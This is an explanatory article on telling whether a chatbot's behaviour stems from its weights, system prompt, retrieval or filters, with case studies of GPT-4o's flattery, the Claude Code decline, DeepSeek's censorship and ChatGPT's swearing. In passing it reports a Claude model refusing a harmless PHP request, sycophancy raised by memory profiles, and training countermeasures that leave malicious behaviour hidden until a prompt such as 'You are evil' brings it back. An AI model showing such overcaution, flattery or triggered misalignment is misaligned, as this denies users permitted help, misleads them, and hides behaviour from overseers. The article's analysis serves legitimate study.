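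Later work weakens that test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested several ways of making models play 15 historical characters, including system prompts and fine-tuning. Both made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character almost every time. But after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, it defended false beliefs from the character's period only 14% of the time when told that many experts disagreed. A more intensive method called character training, which combines preference pairs with the character's descriptions of itself, raised this to 62%. If a model keeps defending a claim when challenged, that is some evidence of training, but if it gives the claim up, the claim may have come from either a prompt or light fine-tuning.

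A model's wording can also suggest which mechanism produced a behaviour. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen-2.5, when told to "act paranoid", mixed paranoid remarks with reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. Versions fine-tuned on paranoid behaviour gave paranoid answers without the reminders or advice.

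Training can also remove signs that a claim came from the system prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its system prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. They then fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the model used the fact as its own knowledge in 86% of replies, up from 9% before fine-tuning. When challenged, it still abandoned the false facts more often than models trained on each fact separately.

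A prompted model and a fine-tuned one may be easier to tell apart in long conversations than in short ones. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker remained. In one set of simulations, the scores of GPT models that relied on a prompt fell by 0.38 and 0.45 in the later turns, while those of the fine-tuned versions changed by −0.03 and +0.13. But fine-tuning reduced the drift in only 12 of the 18 comparisons overall.

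### How the mechanisms change one another's effects

The same prompt can have very different effects on two models, depending on their training. When Hahm and colleagues gave their rubber-duck prompts to a model that had not been trained on the documents about Ducky, the model did not discourage human friendships at all. Training can also make a model less responsive to its prompt. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that families of models trained with automatically checked rewards varied less when the prompt gave them a persona. This made them more reliable on problems with checkable answers but could make them worse at staying in character.

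A trained habit may appear only under the right prompt, which makes it easy to mistake for an effect of the prompt alone. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes an experiment with a goblin habit. After one stage of training by itself, the habit appeared 63.8% of the time under the matching system prompt and 0.4% under others. An outsider who removed the matching prompt would see the habit almost disappear and might conclude that the prompt alone had caused it, although training had put the habit in the weights. After a different stage, the rates were similar, at 40.2% under the matching prompt and 46.4% under others. With both stages, they were 72.8% and 68.0%.

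Attempts to remove bad behaviour can leave it hidden in this way. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a countermeasure that adds a system prompt during training calling the model evil. The model then learns to link the bad behaviour to that prompt and seldom shows it by default. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and prompts about writing code, even secure code, brought back some of it.

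*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found similar hidden behaviour after two other countermeasures: diluting the bad examples with harmless ones, and fine-tuning on good examples afterwards. An outsider can't easily guess which prompts will reveal this behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the internal state a prompt produced in the model predicted the prompt's effect better than its wording did.

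A habit learned in training can also look like the effect of a badly worded instruction or a filter. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary requests that trigger inappropriate behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a harmless PHP function, apparently because the request contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers traced similar failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental patterns in its fine-tuning examples. They could not inspect the commercial models' training data, so the same explanation for those models is an inference.

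A prompt can suppress a trained habit without removing it, as the line against goblins in Codex did, while memory can amplify one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people and built a memory profile of each person. They then asked several models for personal advice, with and without the profile, and measured how often the replies avoided finding any fault with the user. The profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. The effect of memory therefore depends on the model, and a tester using a new account may see less of this agreement than long-standing users do.

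Trained tendencies also influence retrieval, as Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts suggest. Removing those posts would probably have changed the search results without stopping Grok from searching for them.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to separate these causes during an incident. OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not draw attention to it. Users soon posted examples of extravagant praise. Goldman, in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for comments on an outline and reading that the material was "absolutely pivotal". That weekend, outsiders could tell that ChatGPT had changed for many people at once, but new weights, a new system prompt or both would have explained it.

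OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old weights on Monday. After the edit, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt from before and after the edit. The earlier version contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe", while the replacement included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On 29 April, Willison (2025) concluded in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* that the old prompt had caused the flattery, based on McLaughlin's remark and the removal of the "vibe" line.

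The two prompts came from before and after the fix, though, so comparing them couldn't show what had changed when the flattery began. That required a copy of the prompt from before 24 April. Other observers reported that the line about the user's vibe had been there for much longer, and OpenAI later confirmed that it was not the cause, and Willison added a correction. A line that was already in the prompt can't by itself explain a sudden change, although it might have had a new effect on new weights.

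The prompt fix worked, but that did not show what had caused the flattery either. The edit removed the old line and added an instruction against flattery, and that instruction could have reduced the behaviour whatever its cause. The rollback was better evidence, because OpenAI would have had little reason to replace the whole model if a bad line in the prompt had been the only problem.

Outsiders could have learned more from the timing. If the prompt did not change at launch, and the edited version stayed in place during and after the rollback, ChatGPT ran every combination of old and new components within a week:

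| | Earlier prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | Before 24 April | After the rollback |
| New weights | 25 to 27 April | From late on 27 April until the rollback |

Someone who sent the same questions in each period could have estimated the effect of the weights under each prompt, and the effect of the prompt under each set of weights. But few people would have saved replies from before the release, and during the rollback some users would have had the old weights while others still had the new ones.

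OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and promised changes to both training and system prompts. This made training the most likely cause, but the statement did not name a particular reward. Goldman also quoted two outside experts on causes beyond the prompt. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford said that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called such problems a side effect of training. They were right to look at training, but they relied on general knowledge of chatbots, not on evidence that could separate the effects of this update's parts.

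On 2 May OpenAI published a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

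A calculation with invented numbers shows how a new reward can do this while the old one stays in place. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than a plain one on the main reward and 0.6 higher on the ratings. With the main reward alone and β = 0.2, the formula from the section on reward training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−0.4 / 0.2), or about 0.14. If 20% of replies were flattering before training, about 3% would be afterwards. If the two signals are weighted equally, the combined reward favours flattery by 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.65, and the share rises from 20% to 29%.

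OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each of the changes may have played a part. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its tests before release had not exposed the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model.

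By 2 May, outsiders had good reason to believe that the new weights were responsible. They had to rely on OpenAI's account of the role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, because comparing ChatGPT's replies could not separate the reward's effect from those of the other training changes in the same release. OpenAI could have tested that effect by repeating the training without the reward, but its account does not report such an experiment.

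## Finding the cause by changing one component at a time

An outsider can't retrain ChatGPT to test OpenAI's explanation of the flattery. But each change an outsider can make affects only some parts of a deployment, so a series of changes can narrow down the cause even if no single change identifies it.

### Turning a complaint into a rate

The tester starts by defining the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same reply would agree on whether it is there. "ChatGPT has become rude" is too vague to count, but a short program can do most of the counting for "The reply contains a swear word that the user has not used". Scoring flattery takes judgement, so the scorer should not know which version of the chatbot wrote each reply. If a language model does the scoring, the tester needs to keep that model and its instructions fixed, because changing either could look like a change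 in the chatbot.

Counting the replies that contain a word is safer than counting every occurrence. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) describes a study by Vals, a firm that tests AI models, of the working notes that models write during tasks. A model called Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 50 of 2,655 runs, or 1.9%. It used the word 316 times in total, an average of about once every eight runs, but 241 of those uses came from two runaway runs.

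The tester then chooses a fixed list of messages, including some on unrelated subjects as controls, and sends each one several times. Each message goes into a new conversation with memory and custom instructions off, because earlier replies influence later ones. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, putting 80 questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese, to five chat services. They opened a new chat for every question and ran the whole set five times.

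When comparing two conditions, it helps to alternate between them instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Friday. If the provider changes something halfway through, the change then affects both about equally.

### How many replies to collect

Suppose the behaviour appears in a share *p₁* of replies under one condition and *p₂* under the other. The usual estimate of the number of replies needed from each is:

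**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are really the same. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 3% takes 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 replies per condition. Telling 10% from 30% takes about 60, and telling 0.1% from 0.5% takes about 2,900.

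Running several comparisons raises the risk of a false alarm. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Dividing the 5% level by six keeps that chance to at most 5%, but requires about 1,180 replies per condition instead of 765. Tests that compare whole distributions of replies, which the next section covers, can also catch changes the tester did not think to define.

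A result of "no difference" rules out only differences large enough for the sample to detect. For example, if the behaviour appears in 2 of 60 replies with search on and 2 of 60 with search off, we have learned almost nothing about whether search affects it.

### What each comparison can separate

| Change | If the behaviour becomes rarer | If its rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New chat, memory off | Stored notes or earlier messages contributed | The behaviour does not depend on this user's history |
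| Search off | Retrieved text contributed, or prompt lines that come with search | The behaviour does not need search |
| Developer interface, no system prompt | Something in the product contributed, such as its prompt, filters or settings | The weights are the likeliest source |
| Older model, same prompt | The newer weights contributed | Both models share the habit, or it comes from the context |
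| Same weights on another host | The provider's own prompt, filters or software contributed | The weights can produce the behaviour without the provider's service |
| Reworded question | A search query, a filter or a trained trigger may depend on the wording | A general instruction or a broad trained habit is more likely |

Testing in a new chat can help isolate a fault, but it can also hide one, because some behaviours appear only after a long history or in a conversation that has sat idle. A tester who finds nothing in new chats should repeat the test in the kind of conversation where people noticed the problem.

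If the behaviour becomes less frequent when search is off, the tester can check whether the retrieved web pages caused it by pasting the passages from them into the developer interface, with no search tool. If the behaviour comes back, the passages were enough to produce it.

The best way to compare a product with the developer interface is to test the interface twice, first with no system prompt and then with the product's published one. A behaviour that appears only in the second test depends on the prompt. If a behaviour occurs in the product but in neither test, the published prompt isn't enough to explain it. Even when the system prompt is empty, the model may receive text that the developer never sees. OpenAI's ranking of instructions allows for this by placing system messages above the app developer's.

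To compare model versions, the tester needs to hold the prompt text constant. A model's name doesn't reliably identify the version that is running. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports new safety evaluations for an October update to two models that kept their names. A tester who compared "GPT-6 Luna" in September with "GPT-6 Luna" in November might therefore have compared two sets of weights without knowing it.

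Moving a model to another host tests the host's effect only if the weights stay the same, and a similar name doesn't guarantee that. Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right About Chinese AI Models* tried DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen on a laptop, on each maker's own service and on a third company's cloud, with one question on each of two subjects in each setting. That can reveal a striking difference but can't show how often each kind of reply occurs. The third company's cloud is useful because it can run full-size weights that don't fit on a laptop, without the maker's filters. But it may add its own filters, and some hosts store weights at lower precision to save memory, which can alter replies slightly.

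When rewording a question, the tester should keep its meaning and try several versions, since any one may contain a trigger. The tester should also record which sources the chatbot cites, since a new wording may change the search, as it did with Grok 4.

It is easy to date the start of the behaviour if people have saved their old replies. If it started with a model release, the weights are the more likely cause, whereas a change between releases points to a prompt, a setting or the search system. Reports usually lag behind the change, however. Published change logs can help narrow down the date, such as Anthropic's log for Claude Code, which lists new features and altered defaults. These logs record what the company meant to change, so they won't mention a bug that nobody has found.

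If a change makes the behaviour disappear, the tester should undo that change and see whether the behaviour returns. Otherwise the tester might credit the change with the effect of an unrelated update made at the same time. xAI's engineers could delete lines from Grok's real prompt in July 2025, but an outsider can only delete lines from a prompt they supply themselves.

### Combining the results

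The comparisons often support different causes. Bayes' rule, the method used to update odds in the previous section, also works for more than two causes. It multiplies each cause's initial probability by the probability of each result if that cause were responsible, then rescales the products to add up to one.

Suppose a chatbot has picked up an odd habit. The habit persists when the chatbot is used through the developer interface without the product's system prompt, which suggests that training is responsible. But the provider hadn't announced a new model when the habit began, which suggests one of the other causes. The figures in the table are illustrative.

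| | Training | System prompt | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the habit persists without the product prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance that it starts with no announced model change | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| All three multiplied | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Final probability | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The three products add up to 0.116, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The first result alone would raise the probability that training is the cause to 0.92. The second lowers it to 0.78, and would lower it much further if providers always announced new models.

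Multiplying the two results together assumes that they are independent once we know the cause, which could easily be wrong. For example, a provider might put new weights into its chat product before adding them to the developer interface, in which case there would be no announcement and the habit would be missing from the interface. If an unannounced training change left the habit visible in the interface only half the time, the 0.9 would become 0.5 and the probability that training is the cause would fall to 0.66.

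The table also assumes that exactly one of its three causes is responsible, so it leaves out filters, bugs and combinations of causes. If two mechanisms would produce identical replies, as a prompt and a copy of it distilled into the model can, collecting more replies won't change the odds between them.

The conclusion also depends on the initial probabilities, and earlier incidents are the best guide to them. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* argues that when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often a change in the surrounding tools or infrastructure. Someone who agreed might start with a probability of 0.3 that training is responsible and 0.5 that the prompt is. The same two results would then raise the probability for training to 0.57 and lower the probability for the prompt to 0.37.

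### Claude Code in March and April 2026

When Claude Code's work got worse in the spring of 2026, many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Anthropic eventually blamed the three changes described in the first section: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt.

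Anthropic said that none of these three affected the developer interface. Running the same tasks on the same model through Claude Code and through the developer interface should therefore have shown a gap, which would have made the model's weights an unlikely cause. Finding which part of the product was at fault would have taken a different test for each of the three.

The effort setting was the easiest to test because users could change it themselves. Anthropic had lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to freeze. It notified users, but most kept the new default. In an online discussion of the decline, one user said they hadn't known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and that they hadn't had a terrible session since setting effort to the maximum. One person's improvement could be chance, but this is the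 right kind of comparison, and hundreds of users could have repeated it.

A tester who followed the usual advice to start each trial in a new session would have missed the deletion fault. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the fault, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Yet some customers routinely returned to idle sessions. Willison had 11 of them open when the explanation came out, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

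Anthropic added the prompt line on 16 April, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, so a decline that began then would have looked like the new model's fault. The line told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. The 3% drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations appeared in the older Opus 4.6 as well as in Opus 4.7. A user who had stayed with Opus 4.6 could therefore have detected a decline even though the model's weights hadn't changed, but only with a lot of data. By the formula above, detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% would take about 3,760 tasks with the line and as many without it.

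The largest outside investigation used existing records instead of new tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits it to Stella Laurenzo, an engineer. A copy of the report, posted by benvanik (2026) as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, includes a note that Claude produced it from the user's data. The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file) between 30 January and 1 April.

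In its data, Claude read 6.6 files for each one it edited up to 12 February, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A program can count both, so the results don't depend on whether an annoyed user thinks the work has got worse.

The report's explanation was less certain than its measurements. It attributed the decline to an update that removed the model's reasoning from the saved sessions. The update reached more than half of the reasoning blocks on 8 March, the day the user independently noticed a decline. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. Cherny pointed instead to the lower effort setting and to a February change that let the model decide how long to reason. If that is right, two updates arrived within days of each other, and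 the report attributed the decline to the one whose effect was clearly visible in the saved sessions.

The records also show a decline in February that Anthropic's three causes can't account for, although InfoQ says the symptoms align closely with those causes. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Opus 4.6 and the new way of allotting reasoning had both arrived on about 9 February, and either might have contributed.

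The February figures are a limited basis for comparison. The report's percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the early period, compared with nearly 15,000 in the March period. The work also changed, as the user ran one to three sessions at a time in February but five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. A script for catching Claude when it stopped too early triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to the problem, so the earlier zero is not a real baseline. Running a fixed set of tasks every week would have avoided most of these problems.

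Even the fix was hard for outsiders to check. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user improved the output by adding reminders that counteracted them, and InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak, because reminders to check one's work could reduce errors whatever their cause. Deleting the brevity instructions without adding anything would have been a better test.

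### DeepSeek's refusals in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek-R1's refusals to discuss subjects that are sensitive in China are a good case for comparing hosts, because anyone can download the weights. They also show how easily the comparison can go wrong.

Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, describes asking DeepSeek's official app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began typing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." A language model can't take back tokens it has already produced, so other software must have removed the text.

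Ablove and colleagues found more of this software by recording the traffic between their own browser and the five services. Depending on the service, it blocked the question, the search results or the finished answer. Blocks on questions were extremely consistent from one repeat to the next. Blocks on answers were much less consistent, as one would expect, since the answer changes between repeats. Repeating a question can therefore help distinguish a filter that checks questions from one that checks answers, though a firmly trained refusal may be just as consistent as a question filter.

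The developer interface seems to have had a filter too. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used it to ask R1 about 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and eight came back blank. For another 72 topics, R1's visible reasoning used the topic's key words but its final answer contained none of them. None of this happened with 20 control topics. A filter probably caused the errors and blanks. The 72 evasive answers could have come from the weights or from software acting between the reasoning and the answer, and we can't tell which from the interface alone.

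Running R1's weights outside DeepSeek's service removes the company's filters, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the downloadable model still avoided these subjects. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 would not properly answer, after discarding any that at least one of three other companies' models treated as unsafe. R1 skipped its usual reasoning on these questions. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused openly in the rest.

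The researchers had chosen those questions because R1 failed to answer them, so the collection can't show how common the behaviour is. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 avoided every question on 66 of the topics.

The first section mentioned a report that the refusals disappeared when people ran the model on their own computers. R1 is far too large for a laptop, but DeepSeek also released smaller models with "R1" in their names, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Meyer tried one with eight billion parameters on a MacBook, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the suppression of the Uyghurs. When Naseh and colleagues gave the 10,030 questions to six of these smaller models, none avoided more than 0.3% of them. Switching from the app to one of these models removed the filters and replaced the weights in one step, which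 may explain the report.

Naseh and colleagues also showed that a few censored examples can teach a model to avoid a subject. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the mixture. The model then avoided 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also began to avoid some questions on other sensitive subjects. The smaller DeepSeek models almost never refuse, which therefore suggests that DeepSeek's training examples for them included very few censored answers.

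Translating the questions also changed the results. R1 avoided 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The test didn't involve search, so sensitivity to wording can come from the weights alone. A tester who saw these differences in a chat product might wrongly blame a list of banned words or different search results.

Outsiders can't move a model with private weights to another host in this way, and Lin says the boundary between weights and filters in such systems is opaque.

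### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, ChatGPT users began to report that it swore at odd moments. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat in which the writer was complaining about a character in an animated series. The writer had used phrases like "God damn", but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word. The writer's colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a quick search found two discussions on Reddit.

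Two explanations circulated for ChatGPT's swearing, involving changes made on different dates. According to Sina's *OpenAI：免费版升级为GPT-5.6 Luna，付费版模型强化* (2026), OpenAI announced on Thursday 6 August that it would switch every user's default model from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna that week. TechRadar's explanation was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, which OpenAI had updated in the week of the article. Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, on the Russian site Lifehacker, summarises TechRadar's argument. The Model Spec tells models to avoid profanity by default, but lets the style of a conversation override this without an explicit request.

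The timing makes the new model the more likely cause. Khaberni's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا* (2026), published on 18 August, dates the complaints to the previous two weeks, which goes back to about the time of the switch. The updated document came too late to have started them, unless OpenAI changed the model or its prompt before publishing the text. In any case, the Model Spec states aims, and OpenAI could put a new rule about swearing into effect through training, a system prompt or both, so finding the rule in the document doesn't identify the mechanism.

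OpenAI may have given GPT-5.6 Luna a different system prompt, so a new default model does not prove a change in the weights either. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) also connects the swearing with the switch to the new model, but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this. It was unclear whether the company had intended the change.

Some of the Reddit comments that Вильтовский quotes describe ChatGPT as matching the user's style, but one person objected that they never swore. If that person remembers correctly, the user didn't have to swear for ChatGPT to swear, though a heated tone might still have been necessary.

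Screenshots can't show how much the rate rose, or even that it did. Nolan reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April 2026. If each received only one reply a week, and one reply in 1,000 contained an unexpected swear word, there would be 900,000 such replies every week. Once the subject was in the news, people would also have been more likely to notice and post them.

A direct test would use the developer interface, if it still offers both models. The tester would write a set of irritated messages without profanity, such as complaints about fictional characters, and send them to GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Luna with no system prompt. More swearing from Luna would suggest that the weights are responsible. If the models behaved alike, the tester could add an instruction to match the user's tone, then try the same messages in ChatGPT with memory off. Swearing that appeared only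 in ChatGPT would suggest that the product is responsible. Detecting a rise in the swearing rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would require about 2,900 replies per condition, far more than a journalist is likely to collect by hand.

The Vals study from November shows that a model can swear without a user doing so first. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes the study's author, Connor Frank, as saying that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". But those models swore in working notes during difficult tasks, while ChatGPT swore in casual conversation, so the two may have different causes.

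## Statistical tests that use only a chatbot's outputs

Counting swear words won't show that a chatbot has also become vaguer about medicine, but comparing whole replies might. A few hundred replies can be enough to show that two chatbots differ, or that one has changed, but identifying the cause requires further evidence.

### Measuring the distance between two chatbots

The tester sends both chatbots the same questions, several times each. An embedding model, the kind that retrieval systems use for search, turns each reply into a vector. For each question the tester now has two clouds of points and needs a number for how far apart they are. A common choice is the energy distance. If *X* and *X′* are random replies from the first chatbot, and *Y* and *Y′* are random replies from the second:

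**energy distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|**

*E* is an average, and |X − Y| is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The last two terms subtract the variation within each chatbot's replies.

Suppose each vector is a single number, 1 if the reply recommends a herbal remedy and 0 if it doesn't. The first chatbot recommends a remedy 50% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A reply from the first chatbot differs from a reply from the second 50% of the time, so the first term, which is twice that, is 1. Two replies from the first chatbot differ 50% of the time, and two from the second differ 18% of the time. The energy distance is 1 − 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. If both chatbots recommended a remedy 50% of the time, it would be zero.

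The distance between two batches of replies from the same chatbot is rarely exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. In a permutation test, the tester pools the two sets of replies to each question, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

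### Sorting systems by a known difference

With many systems instead of two, a tester can use the distances to train a classifier. Helm and colleagues built three collections of systems. Half the systems in each had a property that an auditor might want to detect:

- **Fine-tuning data.** The researchers fine-tuned 100 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 500 questions and answers each. For 50 of them, between 10% and 100% of this material concerned politics and government.
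- **A biased system prompt.** They gave 100 configurations of the model mistral-small different four-sentence prompts. In 50 of these, one sentence told the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice.
- **Restricted documents.** They connected the model ministral-8b to 120 different document stores about an invented company. Sixty contained only public documents, and the rest also contained confidential files on finance, staff or both.

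Every system in a collection answered the same 200 questions, half of them chosen to expose the difference between two categories of system. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of systems, then used multidimensional scaling to place the systems on a map that matches those distances. They trained a classifier on the map positions and categories of some systems and tested it on the others. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly when they used only the questions chosen to expose the difference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

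| Questions | Fine-tuning data | Biased prompt | Restricted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 61 | 83 |
| 5 | 78 | 67 | 95 |
| 10 | 80 | 75 | 99 |
| 100 | 88 | 96 | 100 |

(The figures for the biased prompt come from a repeat of the experiment on ministral-8b.)

The error on restricted documents was also close to zero when an algorithm used the pattern of replies to choose ten questions, without information about which ones concerned finance or staff. The one-sentence bias was much harder to detect from a few questions. Questions from the other half were less useful but still gave better results than guessing. Fine-tuning on politics, for example, had slightly changed the models' answers to unrelated trivia.

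Helm and colleagues also derived a limit on how often a random set of questions will fail. Let *ρ* be the share of questions that reveal nothing about a particular difference between the systems, and *r* the number of separate differences the classifier needs to detect. The chance that *m* random questions all miss one difference is *ρ* multiplied by itself *m* times. The chance that they miss at least one of the *r* differences is therefore at most:

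**r × ρᵐ**

If 70% of questions reveal nothing and only one difference matters, there is a 2.8% chance that ten questions will all miss it. With five differences, the chance of missing at least one is at most 14%, and asking 20 questions lowers that limit to 0.4%.

The full result also has a term for the number of labelled systems, and asking more questions can't make up for having too few. In a simulation where systems could differ in ten yes-or-no ways, there were 1,024 possible kinds of system but only 100 examples. The classifier did no better than chance in about half the runs, however many questions it used.

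The researchers estimated that a single difference dominated in all three real collections. Their estimates of *ρ* were 0.48 for fine-tuning data, 0.41 for the biased prompt and 0.69 for restricted documents. Restricted documents had the largest share of useless questions but were still the easiest to detect, probably because the useful questions revealed a lot. The formula accounts only for whether a question reveals anything, not how much.

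Each collection varied only one mechanism. All the systems in the second had the same weights, so the classifier could learn to recognise a preference for natural remedies but not whether a prompt or training had produced it. Given a model fine-tuned to prefer natural remedies, it would probably group that model with the systems that had biased prompts. The method also needs labelled systems to learn from. Anyone can write 100 prompts for mistral-small, but only OpenAI could train 50 versions of GPT-4o with the thumbs-up reward and 50 without it.

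### Recognising a system prompt

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could confirm from replies alone that a rival had copied its system prompt. For each of eight sets of questions, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to stand in for the stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. They collected 288,000 replies from four models. Each question's score was the similarity between replies under the original and suspect prompts, minus the similarity between replies under the original and unrelated prompts.

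On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in the output. This average excludes a set of questions on contracts because a loading error supplied the wrong texts. The share was 42.9% for school mathematics, where prompts can lead to different ways of setting out the working, but only 1.7% for a general-knowledge exam in which most questions have a standard answer. Questions that leave the model some choice about how to answer are therefore better for detecting a prompt.

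The researchers reported their results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen true copy scores higher than a randomly chosen non-copy. Suppose two copies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unrelated prompts score 0.7 and 0.2. The copy scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a copy with an unrelated prompt, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

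The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. These figures are for single questions, and combining questions gives a more reliable answer. The researchers calculated that a majority vote over 25 questions would catch more than 99.9% of copies, assuming the questions are independent, which they acknowledge is only approximately true.

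When Chen and colleagues added one sentence to the copied prompt asking for a formal academic tone, the test's AUC on a task with very short answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. On the general-knowledge exam, the AUC hardly changed, going from 0.855 to 0.863. If a provider changes only the tone its prompt asks for, a test based on short answers may wrongly suggest that the provider has replaced the whole prompt.

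### Identifying a chatbot through conversation

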